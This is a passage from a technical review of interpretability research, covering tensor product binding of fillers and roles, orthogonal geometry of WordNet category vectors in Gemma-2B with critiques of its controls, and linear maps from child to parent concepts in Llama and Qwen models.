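| Rome ⊗ Ann = (2, 1) ⊗ (1, 0) | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Oslo ⊗ Bob = (1, 3) ⊗ (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Sum for Ann in Rome, Bob in Oslo | 3, 1 | 4, 3 |
| Sum for Ann in Oslo, Bob in Rome | 3, 2 | 4, 1 |

The two texts now have different representations. We can recover where Ann lives with a vector whose inner product is 1 with Ann's vector and 0 with Bob's. The vector (1, −1) meets both conditions. Its inner products with the rows of the first sum are (3 − 1, 4 − 3) = (2, 1), the vector for Rome. For the second sum, they are (3 − 2, 4 − 1) = (1, 3), the vector for Oslo. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) calls this step unbinding. It is exact as long as no role vector is a linear combination of the others. A third person would break this condition in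 two dimensions, but activations have thousands of dimensions.

### Replacing activations with a formula

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, asked whether ordinary networks develop such representations without anyone building them in. Their method, DISCOVER, has three steps:

1. Choose the fillers and a role scheme, which is a rule that gives each filler its role.
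2. Train a vector for every filler and every role, together with a matrix W and a vector b, so that W M + b comes as close as possible to the network's activation. W and b allow for the network stretching, rotating or shifting the whole space.
3. Put the result in place of the activation and check whether the network still gives the right output.

The training in step 2 optimizes only for matching activations, not for correct output. This leaves less room for the training itself to create a success than when an alignment map is trained on the results of swaps.

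McCoy and colleagues began with small networks that copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. They compared five role schemes, shown here for the letter M in the list Q M Z C:

| Role scheme | Role of M |
|---|---|
| Left to right | second |
| Right to left | third from last |
| Bidirectional | second and third from last |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z |
| Bag of words | the same as every other letter |

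With bidirectional roles, the networks still produced the whole list correctly at least 97.3 percent of the time on average for every combination of task and network type. The neighbour scheme did worse even though it has 729 roles and the bidirectional scheme has 21, so extra parameters don't explain the good fit. Bag-of-words roles failed on these tasks but worked fairly well on networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task that doesn't depend on the original order. The method therefore doesn't find order in every network.

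The main experiment tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting a sentence. At every layer, McCoy and colleagues replaced the activations for all parts of the input that varied between prompts, then let the model write its answer from the replacements. They compared a bag of words, roles based on word order, and roles specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object". For both kinds of role, they tried one version in which each activation represents only its own token and another in which it also represents all earlier tokens.

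Task-specific roles that included the earlier tokens did best on all six tasks. The substitution reduced accuracy most in arithmetic, by 2.36 percent.

### Editing one part of the structure

If an activation is a sum of filler–role products, then subtracting one product and adding another should change one part and leave the rest alone. McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit on GPT-OSS, and on average 90.3 percent of the edits gave the intended output. Some changed a filler and others moved a filler to a new role:

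| Edit | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Replace a number, so that −2 + 3 × −4 gives −34 instead of −14 | 97.8 |
| Swap two numbers in an expression | 97.8 |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0 |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0 |
| Move a phrase such as "near the runner" in the same way | 89.2 |
| Move a clause such as "who helped the spy" in the same way | 95.8 |

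Most filler changes worked almost as well when the edit covered only the word's own position. Role changes worked much less well unless the edit also covered the later positions. A word's identity thus seems fairly local, while its place in the structure seems to be spread over several activations.

McCoy and colleagues tested whether edits that move an adjective only change its place in the word order. They used sentence pairs like "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". Making the librarian popular moves the adjective from fifth to eighth word in both sentences, but changes its grammatical role differently in each. Edits made for the same sentence structure worked 94 to 100 percent of the time. Edits made for the other structure worked at most 7 percent of the time in pairs like this one, but up to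 61 percent in pairs with relative clauses. Grammatical role clearly matters, though word order may explain some of the mismatched edits' success with relative clauses.

The method could also have memorised a separate vector for every combination, such as "scientist as subject". McCoy and colleagues therefore left some combinations out of the training and tested the formula on them. If three words in a sentence are in unfamiliar roles, guessing which word has which role has a one in six chance of getting all three right. For GPT-OSS, the formula did far better than guessing on every task except arithmetic, so memorised combinations can't explain its results on the other tasks.

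### Other structures that would fit as well

A good approximation shows that a structure is sufficient for the behaviour tested, but not that the model uses only that structure. For example, bidirectional roles would be a perfect fit for a network that counts only from the left, because they include the left-to-right position. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this and did not look for the smallest scheme that works.

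They trained a separate network to write out a sentence from GPT-OSS's activation at the full stop. For sentences with varied grammar, it got 71 percent right from the middle layer's real activations and 96 percent from DISCOVER's approximations of them. They conclude that the model holds a noisy version of a clean structure. But DISCOVER computes its approximation from the words of the sentence, so it can restore words that the model had partly lost. A successful substitution can therefore hide gaps in the model's own representation.

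Other accounts of binding are also consistent with a good tensor product fit. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a grid with one index for the entity and one for the relation, so "where Bob lives" and "where Bob works" have different cells. *Slot Machines* (2026) finds largely perpendicular slots for the current entity and the previous one. Either account becomes a tensor product representation if its cells or slots are treated as roles, so a good fit doesn't show which is correct. Edits that change only the entity index, or only the contents of one slot, could distinguish between them.

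### Changing facts and nested structures

The GPT-OSS experiments used fixed templates, single-token words and facts that stay the same. In ordinary text, facts can change, as when Ann moves to Oslo. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found a small set of attention heads that handles such updates in Gemma and Llama models. Attention scores come from comparing a query vector at one position with a key vector at another. The links appear in both kinds of vector in Gemma but mainly in the keys in Llama, so models that behave alike can store the same link differently.

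The evidence also depends on which part of an activation researchers examine. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters on sentences in which, for example, either the doctor or the nurse treats the other. Linear probes could read who did what almost perfectly from the full residual stream, but they did worse on the part of each activation that consists of J-lens word vectors than on a random part of the same size. The J-lens therefore doesn't show who treated whom for two reasons: it returns a flat list, and the part it reads holds little of that information in a form that a linear probe can find. Removing the J-lens part damaged binding specifically in only one of the three models.

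Nesting is a harder case because a filler can itself be a structure with fillers and roles, like what Carol thinks in "Carol thinks that Ann lives in Rome". A tensor product representation can bind the whole table for Ann and Rome to a role for Carol's thought. With two-number vectors, that turns a table of four numbers into a block of eight, and each further level doubles the size again. McCoy and colleagues did not test this kind of representation. Some of their sentences contain clauses within clauses, but the formula treats a role such as "adjective in the clause describing the object" as a single label with its own vector, so it has no vector for a role one level deeper than any in its training data. A test of nesting would build the deeper role from the shallower ones, fit the formula only to shallow sentences, and then substitute the formula into the model on deeper ones.

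## Category hierarchies as orthogonal directions

A dog is a mammal in any context, so a model can store this relation in its weights instead of inferring it from the prompt. One place to look for it is the unembedding matrix, which holds one fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary. If these vectors reflect how categories nest, the vectors for "dog", "mammal" and "animal" should have a geometric relation that those for "dog", "furniture" and "animal" lack.

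To test this on hundreds of categories, researchers usually use WordNet, a hand-built database of English. WordNet groups words into sets of synonyms, or synsets, with one synset per meaning, and links the synsets by "is a kind of". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) lists all the words in each synset and in every synset below it. "Dog" is therefore on the lists for dog, mammal and animal, and the animal list contains the whole mammal list. The lists also include plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms.

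Their main model was Gemma-2B, an open model from Google with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and vectors of 2,048 numbers. They kept every synset with at least 50 words in that vocabulary, which left 593 noun and 364 verb categories.

### What a vector for "animal" should do

Adding a vector v to the final activation changes each token's score by the inner product of v with that token's unembedding vector. Park and colleagues start from the premise that adding the vector for "animal" should make animal words more probable as a group without favouring mammals over birds. If it did favour mammals, the vector would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

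It follows that "dog" and "eagle" must have the same inner product with the animal vector, and so must all other animal words. All the words that don't name animals must share a second, lower value, which becomes zero with a suitable choice of origin. If g(y) is the vector of token y and v_w is the vector for category w, then

v_w · g(y) = ‖v_w‖² if y belongs to w, and 0 if it does not

This also fixes the length of v_w, so that category vectors can be added and subtracted.

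The vectors g(y) are not the raw unembedding vectors γ(y) but a whitened version of them:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − average of γ)

Whitening subtracts the average vector and then rescales the space until the vectors vary equally in every direction. A step like this is needed because the raw angles are arbitrary. Stretching all unembedding vectors along one axis, and shrinking the final activations along it by the same factor, would change the angles between words without changing any probabilities. Park and colleagues argue that after whitening, the vector for reading a concept is the same as the vector for adding it, and that concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, are orthogonal (perpendicular). Using whitening is an assumption about how to measure angles, and Yao, Li and Liu say such comparisons need an assumption of this kind.

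The main theorem then takes one step. The difference v_mammal − v_animal separates mammals from other animals. Steering towards "animal" must not affect that contrast, so

v_animal · (v_mammal − v_animal) = 0

For example, animal could be (2, 0, 0), mammal (2, 1, 0) and bird (2, 0, 1). Mammal minus animal is (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to (2, 0, 0). Each further step down the hierarchy adds another perpendicular vector, as in the ideal tree that Coenen and colleagues used to explain structural probes. The theorem describes the geometry that follows if vectors with the required properties exist, but only measurements can show whether a trained model has them.

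### Measurements in Gemma-2B

Park and colleagues estimated each category vector from the words on its list. Let μ be the mean of their whitened vectors and Σ their covariance. The estimate is

u = Σ⁻¹μ / ‖Σ⁻¹μ‖

v_w = (u · μ) u

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the category's words differ. If the words vary equally in all directions, v_w is the mean μ, so the worked examples below use the mean.

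To check that such vectors exist, Park and colleagues fitted each one on 70 percent of the words in its category and tested it on the other 30 percent. The inner product of a word's vector with v_w, divided by ‖v_w‖², should be 1 for members and 0 for other words. For most noun categories, the held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the values for held-out members also fell to about 0.

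They then calculated how adding a contrast between two categories would change the scores. For pairs of words, one from each category, the table gives the average change in the difference between the two words' scores and the standard deviation across pairs.

| Contrast added | Change in that contrast | Contrast one level or more below | Change in the lower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal → reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
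| fluid → solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal → food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist → contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete → player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170. The odds of a reptile word over a mammal word hardly change on average, but the standard deviation of 1.22 means that the odds for a typical pair rise or fall by a factor of about three.

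Computing these figures requires no prompt, because the change in a score difference is the same inner product in every context. Like any steering result, they don't show that the model uses these vectors in its own computation.

Park and colleagues measured the cosine between v_parent and v_child − v_parent across the hierarchy. It was close to 0 for nouns and for verbs, and also in LLaMA-3-8B, but not when they left out the whitening. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) gives separate evidence that raw angles are a poor guide, reporting that a sparse autoencoder found no meaningful features in an unembedding matrix without whitening.

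### Bleggs and rubes

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that we can learn little about Gemma from this geometry. They found the same geometry for categories of randomly chosen words, for opposites such as joy and sadness, and for an unembedding matrix of random numbers. In their view, whitening a high-dimensional space makes almost all vectors in it nearly orthogonal. Two random vectors of 2,048 numbers do typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

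They illustrate the argument with a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, whose whitened vectors are exactly perpendicular to each other and have length 1. They sort the tokens into meaningless categories. Tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", and d, e and f are "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip".

| Vector | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| blegg | mean of a, b and c | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0) |
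| lant | a | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| lant − blegg | | (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0) |

The inner product of the first and last rows is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, as the theorem requires for a parent and child. Golechha and colleagues write the blegg vector as the sum of a, b and c, which would give an inner product of −2. The example needs the mean instead, which is also closer to what Park and colleagues computed.

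The same thing happens for any nested lists. Take a parent list of m words and a child list of n words, all of them on the parent list too, with perpendicular vectors of length 1. The squared length of the parent's mean is the average of all m × m inner products between its words. Only the m products of a word with itself are 1 and the rest are 0, so the average is m/m² = 1/m. The inner product of the child's mean with the parent's mean is the average of n × m products, of which n are 1, and that is also 1/m. Subtracting one from the other gives

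(v_child − v_parent) · v_parent = 1/m − 1/m = 0

The result holds whenever the parent category's word list includes the child's words, regardless of how many there are or what they mean. Park and colleagues derive the same result for random vectors in an appendix.

The result for joy and sadness is less damaging. Golechha and colleagues expected words for joy to lie on the negative side of the sadness vector, but found them spread around zero. The definition puts every word that lacks an attribute at zero, so "delight" should be as neutral on sadness as "table". Any opposition between joy and sadness would appear in the contrast vector, joy minus sadness.

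### Breaking the set inclusion

In one control, Park and colleagues replaced each true parent with a random category. The cosine then moved far from 0, which they took as evidence that high dimensionality does not explain the result. The control is too weak to show this, because a vocabulary of random vectors would also give 0 for nested lists and about −0.71 for unrelated ones. If two unrelated categories have perpendicular vectors of equal length, say (1, 0) for the child and (0, 1) for the "parent", the difference is (1, −1) and its cosine with the parent is −1/√2, or about −0.71.

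Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, found exactly these two numbers in vision and language models: 0.00 for true parents and −0.71 for random ones. The −0.71 suggests that unrelated concepts are perpendicular in those models, but it doesn't show that the 0.00 for true parents has anything to do with meaning.

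Shuffling the vectors among the words is a better control because it keeps the lists nested and destroys everything else. With complete word lists, the shuffled vectors also gave a cosine near 0, as the blegg argument predicts. Park and colleagues therefore drew a separate random sample of 70 percent of the words for each category. A child category's sample contains words missing from its parent's sample, so the lists no longer nest. The cosine stayed near 0 for Gemma's real vectors but moved to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones.

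An example shows where the shift comes from. Suppose again that all word vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and that the parent category has 200 words and the child category has 50.

1. The samples contain 140 and 35 words. On average, 70 percent of the child's 35 words, or 24.5, are also in the parent's sample.
2. The squared length of the parent's mean is 1/140.
3. The inner product of the two means is 24.5/(35 × 140) = 0.7/140.
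4. The inner product of v_child − v_parent with v_parent is therefore 0.7/140 − 1/140 = −0.3/140, which is no longer zero.
5. Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors gives a cosine of about −0.16.

In general, if a share p of the child's words is in the parent's sample and the parent's sample is r times as large as the child's, the cosine is

−(1 − p) / √(r + 1 − 2p)

| Situation | p | r | Cosine |
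|---|---|---|---|
| Complete nested lists | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Separate 70% samples, 200 and 50 words | 0.7 | 4 | −0.16 |
| Separate 70% samples, 200 and 100 words | 0.7 | 2 | −0.24 |
| Unrelated lists of equal size | 0 | 1 | −0.71 |

Perpendicular word vectors would thus produce all of the control results. Gemma's real vectors differ from this pattern only in the test with separate samples, so that test provides most of the evidence.

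We would expect this departure if the words of a category resemble one another. Suppose every animal word has its own part of length 1 plus a common component with squared length 0.1. The inner product in step 4 stays at −0.3/140 because the common component cancels in the difference. But the parent's mean is now almost four times as long, so the cosine shrinks from −0.16 to −0.04. Omitting words from the parent's sample no longer makes much difference because the remaining animal words contain the same component.

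### What the control leaves standing

Some of the resemblance between words may come from different forms of the same word. The lists contain plurals and capitalised forms, and Park and colleagues sampled tokens, so the parent's sample might include "dogs" and "Dog" when it lacks "dog". These forms probably have similar vectors in Gemma, so the lists remain nested in effect. Shuffling gives every form an unrelated vector, which actually breaks the nesting. If every word had four forms with identical vectors, and different words were still perpendicular, the cosine for the 200 and 50 words would be about −0.05 even with no animal component. Sampling whole words with all their forms would remove this explanation. The same problem affects the held-out 30 percent of words in the first test.

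Orthogonality also does not show that mammals and birds have anything in common. Suppose "animal" consists of four groups of equal size, with perpendicular vectors M₁ to M₄ of length 1. The mean of all animals is (M₁ + M₂ + M₃ + M₄)/4. Its squared length is 4/16 = 1/4, and its inner product with M₁ is also 1/4, so M₁ minus the mean is perpendicular to the mean. The animal vector therefore passes the orthogonality test even though it is only an average of unrelated groups.

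Sibling categories give better evidence for a shared component. Their lists hardly overlap, so set inclusion can't explain similarity between their vectors. In the three-number example, mammal (2, 1, 0) and bird (2, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.8 because both contain the animal vector. Park and colleagues found that sibling categories in Gemma also have similar vectors, and that the similarity disappears after shuffling.

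The steering table is harder to interpret because Park and colleagues fitted its vectors on the complete lists, including the words whose scores they then compared. Random vectors give a rough baseline. If their average squared length is 2,048, as it is after whitening, two invented categories of 150 words each would produce a change of √(2,048 × 2/150) ≈ 5.2 in their own contrast, and about 0 in a contrast between two of their subcategories. The plant and animal row could therefore look much the same with random vectors. By this estimate, random vectors would not produce the change of 14.42 for scientists and contestants, because even two categories of 50 words, the minimum size, would give only about 9. The words in those categories evidently share something, though word forms may again contribute.

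Park and colleagues' controls do not address the objection to polytopes. Park and colleagues represent a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, by the shape whose corners are the category vectors, and report that these shapes are simplices (a triangle for three alternatives, a tetrahedron for four). But any three points that aren't on a line form a triangle, and almost any four vectors in 2,048 dimensions form a tetrahedron. As expected, Golechha and colleagues found simplices for random categories too. A more demanding prediction is that each category's words should cluster around its corner. Park and colleagues' plots show this, but again for words that they used to find the corners.

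*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) still uses this measure and reports that in Qwen3-4B the Germanic languages form a simplex roughly orthogonal to the direction for the Germanic family. The simplex is unsurprising for the reason just given. The orthogonality may also be unsurprising if the family direction is close to an average over its languages.

Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, applied Park and colleagues' estimator to mathematical structures such as groups and rings. Each concept had its own set of 35 to 90 short texts, so a child concept's examples were not included in its parent's. The orthogonality did not hold. The cause is unclear, because the vectors came from middle-layer activations and each set contained far fewer texts than an activation has dimensions, so estimates for related concepts could differ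 by chance. Still, the result shows that the orthogonality doesn't automatically carry over to other ways of collecting examples.

### A tree in the statistics of text

Suppose that Gemma's vectors do resemble one another more for related categories. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simple reason: words that are close in WordNet appear near each other in text more often. They measured this on English Wikipedia with the statistic

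M(i, j) = 2 (P(i, j) − P(i) P(j)) / (P(i, j) + P(i) P(j))

Here P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur within 16 words of each other, with nearer pairs given more weight, and P(i) P(j) is the probability expected by chance. M is 0 for words that occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 for words that do so three times as often. The average M fell as the number of WordNet links between two words, d, increased. It followed roughly 1.967 × e^(−1.235 d), so each additional link reduced the average to about 29 percent of its previous value.

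Word2vec, a method older than transformers, learns one vector per word from such co-occurrences. Its inner products approximate M, so a pattern in M becomes a pattern in the vectors. Take the four words "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree". Birds and fish are two links apart, by way of "animal", as are flowers and trees by way of "plant". A bird and a flower are four links apart, by way of "organism". If M halves with every link, the inner products are proportional to these numbers:

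| | bird | fish | flower | tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 16 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| fish | 4 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| flower | 1 | 1 | 16 | 4 |
| tree | 1 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

The principal components of the vectors are the patterns that multiplying by this table only rescales. For example, multiplying the first row by (1, 1, −1, −1) gives 16 + 4 − 1 − 1 = 18, and the other rows give 18, −18 and −18, so the table scales this pattern by 18. This factor measures how much of the variation lies along the component.

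| Pattern over bird, fish, flower, tree | What it separates | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | nothing | 22 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | animals from plants | 18 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | birds from fish | 12 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | flowers from trees | 12 |

Nava and Wyart proved that the leading component for each split gets weaker from the top of the tree to the bottom, so broad divisions come before fine ones. This holds for every tree in which each node above the bottom level has two children, as long as M is positive and falls with distance. The strongest component overall depends only on a word's depth in the tree. The proof concerns strength within one set of vectors, so it doesn't establish whether successive layers also resolve broad categories before fine ones.

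To test the prediction, they sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words below each of several WordNet concepts, such as organism and cognition. They excluded ambiguous words and used only one word per concept, which kept plurals and capitalised forms from inflating the result. For word2vec-style vectors and for Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors, the principal components matched the theory much better than after shuffling. The match in Gemma did not depend on whitening, but it was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma and of a small Llama model.

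Nava and Wyart also repeated Park and colleagues' orthogonality test on artificial vectors computed from the fitted curve, using the same estimator and separate 70 percent samples. The cosine was again close to 0 for true parents and far from 0 for random ones, although it varied more than in Gemma. For true parents, it was not exactly 0 even without noise. Each concept had only one vector, so the result shows that near-orthogonality can persist under this sampling even without plural or capitalized variants of a word.

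The artificial vectors contain the tree by construction, because the curve takes WordNet distance as its input. The experiment therefore shows that having similarity fall with tree distance is enough to produce near-orthogonality. The link to real text depends on the measured fall in co-occurrence, which is an average over word pairs that differ a good deal. The theory applies directly only to word2vec, and Nava and Wyart leave open its extension to transformer training.

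### Artefact or inheritance

The simplices and the zero cosine for complete word lists also appear in vectors that contain no information about meaning, so the method alone can account for them. The broad-to-fine components and the similarity between sibling categories disappear when the vectors are shuffled, so they are properties of Gemma, whatever their origin.

Such properties can affect what the model writes, since the unembedding vectors help determine every token's score. A final activation that raises the score of "dog" will tend to raise the scores of words with similar vectors too. The structure is real even if it comes from word statistics, but that origin changes what it is evidence for. Park and colleagues explain the orthogonality by what the vectors do, which is to give separate control over each concept. Nava and Wyart argue that pairwise similarities between words are enough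 to produce it, without a mechanism in the model for handling hierarchy.

Nava and Wyart also say that usefulness does not drive the geometry, but their results don't establish this. Grouping animals together may help a model predict words, in which case usefulness and co-occurrence statistics would favour the same vectors. Words whose co-occurrences don't match their taxonomy could help separate the two causes. For example, "whale" may well appear near "fish" and "ship" more often than near "mole". If its vector were still closer to those of other mammals than its co-occurrences predict, something besides pairwise statistics would have to be involved.

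Gangloff compared vectors for mathematical concepts with simple word statistics computed from the same texts. Both reflected how close two concepts are in the hierarchy. After subtracting what the word statistics could predict, Gangloff found no remaining relation between the vectors and distance in the hierarchy. The vectors also did not show which of two related concepts includes the other.

Co-occurrence is symmetric, since "mammal" appears near "animal" exactly as often as "animal" appears near "mammal", but "is a kind of" is asymmetric. Park and colleagues' test is asymmetric too, because swapping parent and child in the three-number example gives (2, 1, 0) · (0, −1, 0) = −1 instead of 0. But this asymmetry comes from the lengths of the vectors, and when word vectors are perpendicular, a longer list always has a shorter mean. At least part of the asymmetry may therefore come from WordNet's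 lists rather than from the model.

The vector for "animal" in this test is likewise an average over a list of animals, not the vector of the token "animal", so someone who had only Gemma's unembedding matrix could not use the test to discover that mammals are animals. The principal components come closer to recovering a hierarchy from the vectors themselves, because they separate animals from plants without category labels, but they are still computed from words that someone chose from WordNet.

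Both methods work mainly with the unembedding matrix and with concepts named by a single token. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that this excludes concepts with multi-token names, such as "Babe Ruth" as a kind of baseball player, and representations in layers before the last.

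## Parent and child concepts in the middle layers

Middle-layer activations, unlike unembedding vectors, exist for names of any length and vary with context, so a hierarchy of people, places or companies could be visible in them. Researchers have looked for this hierarchy using maps from a labelled child, such as Tokyo, to its parent, Japan. They have also used sparse autoencoders, which need no labels.

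### From Tokyo to Japan and back

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, from some of the researchers behind the study of entity mentions, introduces Linear Hierarchical Encoding, or LHE. It extends linear relational embeddings, which replace a model's computation for one relation with a single linear map. The method has three steps:

1. Run prompts that name both a child and its parent. Let s be the activation at the last token of the child's name in an earlier layer, and o the average activation over the parent's tokens in a later one. In Llama 3.1 8B, these are layers 12 and 21 of 32.
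2. Average the Jacobians for eight child–parent pairs to get a matrix W and a vector b such that o ≈ W s + b.
3. Run the map backwards to get a vector for each parent in the space of child activations:

v_Japan = average of W†(o − b) over examples whose parent is Japan, scaled to length 1

W† is an approximate inverse of W that keeps only the directions in which W has the largest effect. Suppose W multiplies the first number of an activation by 2 and the second by 0.01. An exact inverse would multiply the second number, and any error in it, by 100. An approximate inverse that keeps one direction halves the first number and sets the second to zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, LHE kept 160 of 4,096 directions.

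To decode a child's parent, LHE picks the parent vector that has the largest inner product with the child's activation. To steer Tokyo from Japan to France, it edits the activation at the last token of "Tokyo" in every layer:

h′ = h + β ‖h‖ (v_France − v_Japan)

The strength β is about 0.1. Steering succeeds if the model then gives France a higher probability than Japan.

The paper covers five domains: places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. Concepts form chains such as Lionel Messi, soccer player, athlete, and every child has exactly one parent. The paper uses only pairs that the model identified correctly in a multiple-choice test. Each domain has a separate map for each level.

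The test also holds out whole branches. For places, W and b are fitted on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, then tested on Asia and Africa. This shows that the map works on new branches, but getting the vector for Japan still requires prompts that pair Japanese places with "Japan". Because those prompts also name the child places, the vector may partly reflect what Japanese places have in common.

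### Decoding and steering

| Model | Decoding accuracy | Steering success | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.0034 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.0014 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.0012 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.0136 |

Simpler methods applied to the same activations are stronger baselines than random directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, representing a parent concept by the average activation of its children gave an accuracy of 0.40 and a steering success of 0.16. A linear classifier reached 0.55 and 0.35, although its training data included some of the test examples.

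The steering figures depend on a lenient criterion, since the new parent only has to rank above the old one. In a related test where the new and old parents had the same higher ancestors, the new parent ranked first among all the options in 31 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's answers, up from 1 percent without the edit. The edits also made 21 percent of previously correct answers wrong when applied to children of a third, unrelated parent.

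Steering works mainly in the early layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, editing only layers 1 to 10 gave a success rate of 0.40, compared with 0.04 for layers 12 to 21 and 0.002 for layers 21 to 30. By the later layers, attention has probably already moved the relevant information to other token positions, as in factual recall.

Qwen3 14B has the largest gap between decoding and steering. For organisms, LHE decoded 76 percent of parents but steered only 12 percent. The paper interprets this as information that can be decoded but has little effect on the output. However, LHE uses the same vector for both tasks, and a vector that decodes well may steer poorly. Steering success also depends on the prompt. When plain sentences replaced multiple-choice questions, even averaged child activations steered Qwen3 14B's answers about organisms in 54 percent of cases, up from 15 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B's average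 steering success with LHE rose from 0.56 to 0.80. Low success in one format is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use the hierarchy.

The researchers also tested maps fitted on one domain in another. In Llama 3.1 8B, decoding stayed fairly accurate for many pairs of domains, but steering success fell sharply, almost to zero for some pairs. Decoding may stay accurate partly because only the map comes from the wrong domain, while the parent vectors are still based on activations of the right parents.

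They conclude that the directions that influence predictions are specific to each domain. However, a single map fitted on examples from all five domains lowered steering success from 0.56 to 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B, but by at most 0.04 in the other three models. A map may need examples from a domain to steer well in it, but in most of these models one map can work for several domains.

### What the controls rule out

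To check that LHE matches each child with its own parent, the researchers shuffled the parent labels of the test examples. Accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.75 to 0.007. But the accuracy of any good predictor would drop in this test, because the shuffle gave every child a wrong parent. A predictor that correctly answers "Japan" for Tokyo is marked wrong when Tokyo is labeled with another parent.

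The control rules out that LHE only distinguishes children from parents in general, though its accuracy among many candidates had already made this unlikely. Shuffling the labels before fitting, as in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, would show how much LHE can memorise. Applying LHE to an untrained model would show how much it can get from the names alone. For example, "The New York Times Company" contains the name of its top category, "company".

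The paper also concludes that the five domains have a similar internal organisation even though they use different directions. It compares the domains' parent vectors using persistent homology, which grows a ball around each vector and records the sizes at which separate groups merge and loops appear or close. The more similar the records of two sets of vectors, the smaller the distance between them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average distance was 1.88 between two domains and 4.87 between a domain and a baseline. The baselines were random vectors and nouns from four collections of text.

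These baselines differ from the domains in processing as well as hierarchy. LHE passes the domain vectors through an approximate inverse, averages them and scales them to length 1, while the noun vectors are raw activations. If one set of points is a copy of another at ten times the size, its groups merge at ten times the radius, so the method counts the two sets as different. The processing alone could therefore explain the gap. A fairer baseline would assign the same children to random parents and then repeat the procedure.

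Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, use a stricter baseline to compare how different models arrange the same words. They count only similarity above a threshold set by 200 random reorderings of the data. Their experiments provide no evidence about hierarchy because they don't test parent and child concepts.

### Moving Tokyo to France

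If a model represents Tokyo's place in a hierarchy, changing its country should also make its region and continent match the new country. Changing the country to France should change the region to Western Europe and the continent to Europe, while changing it to China should leave both the same. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* tests this by editing only the direct parent and then asking about each ancestor in a separate prompt. The examples in each prompt show which level the question is about.

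When an ancestor should change, the edit succeeds if the new label scores higher than the old one. When the ancestor should stay the same, the correct label must still rank first among all the options. The table shows the results for 361 places in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Where the new country is | Country | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same region | 0.42 (change) | 0.85 (stay) | 0.85 (stay) |
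| Same continent, other region | 0.32 (change) | 0.55 (change) | 0.85 (stay) |
| Other continent | 0.30 (change) | 0.56 (change) | 0.63 (change) |

An edit that does nothing leaves every ancestor in place, so high "stay" figures can make a method look better than it is. Averaged child activations, the weakest method at producing changes, had slightly higher "stay" figures, at 0.86 to 0.87. When LHE fails, it also usually leaves the original label in place. Across all domains, 65 percent of the required changes failed in Llama 3.1 8B, and in 83 percent of those failures the original label still ranked first.

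The table also doesn't show how often all three answers are right for the same place. In the first row, that share could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.42.

The success rates in the bottom row are evidence against a change spreading upwards from country to region to continent. If the continent changed only when the country did, its success rate could not exceed the country's 0.30. It was 0.63, so at least 0.33 of the places changed continent without changing country, which is more than half of those that changed continent. Other cases are more extreme. When the researchers gave people in Qwen3 14B a new occupation from a different broad group, the direct parent never changed, but the group did for 57 percent of them.

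A simpler explanation is that the edit changes each level directly. Suppose Tokyo's activation has a strong component for Japan and a weaker one for Asia, and the vectors for Japan and France contain components for their continents:

| | Japan | France | Asia | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo before the edit | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Edit | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Tokyo after the edit | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

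Japan still beats France, but Europe now beats Asia. The model doesn't need to derive the continent from the country to give these answers.

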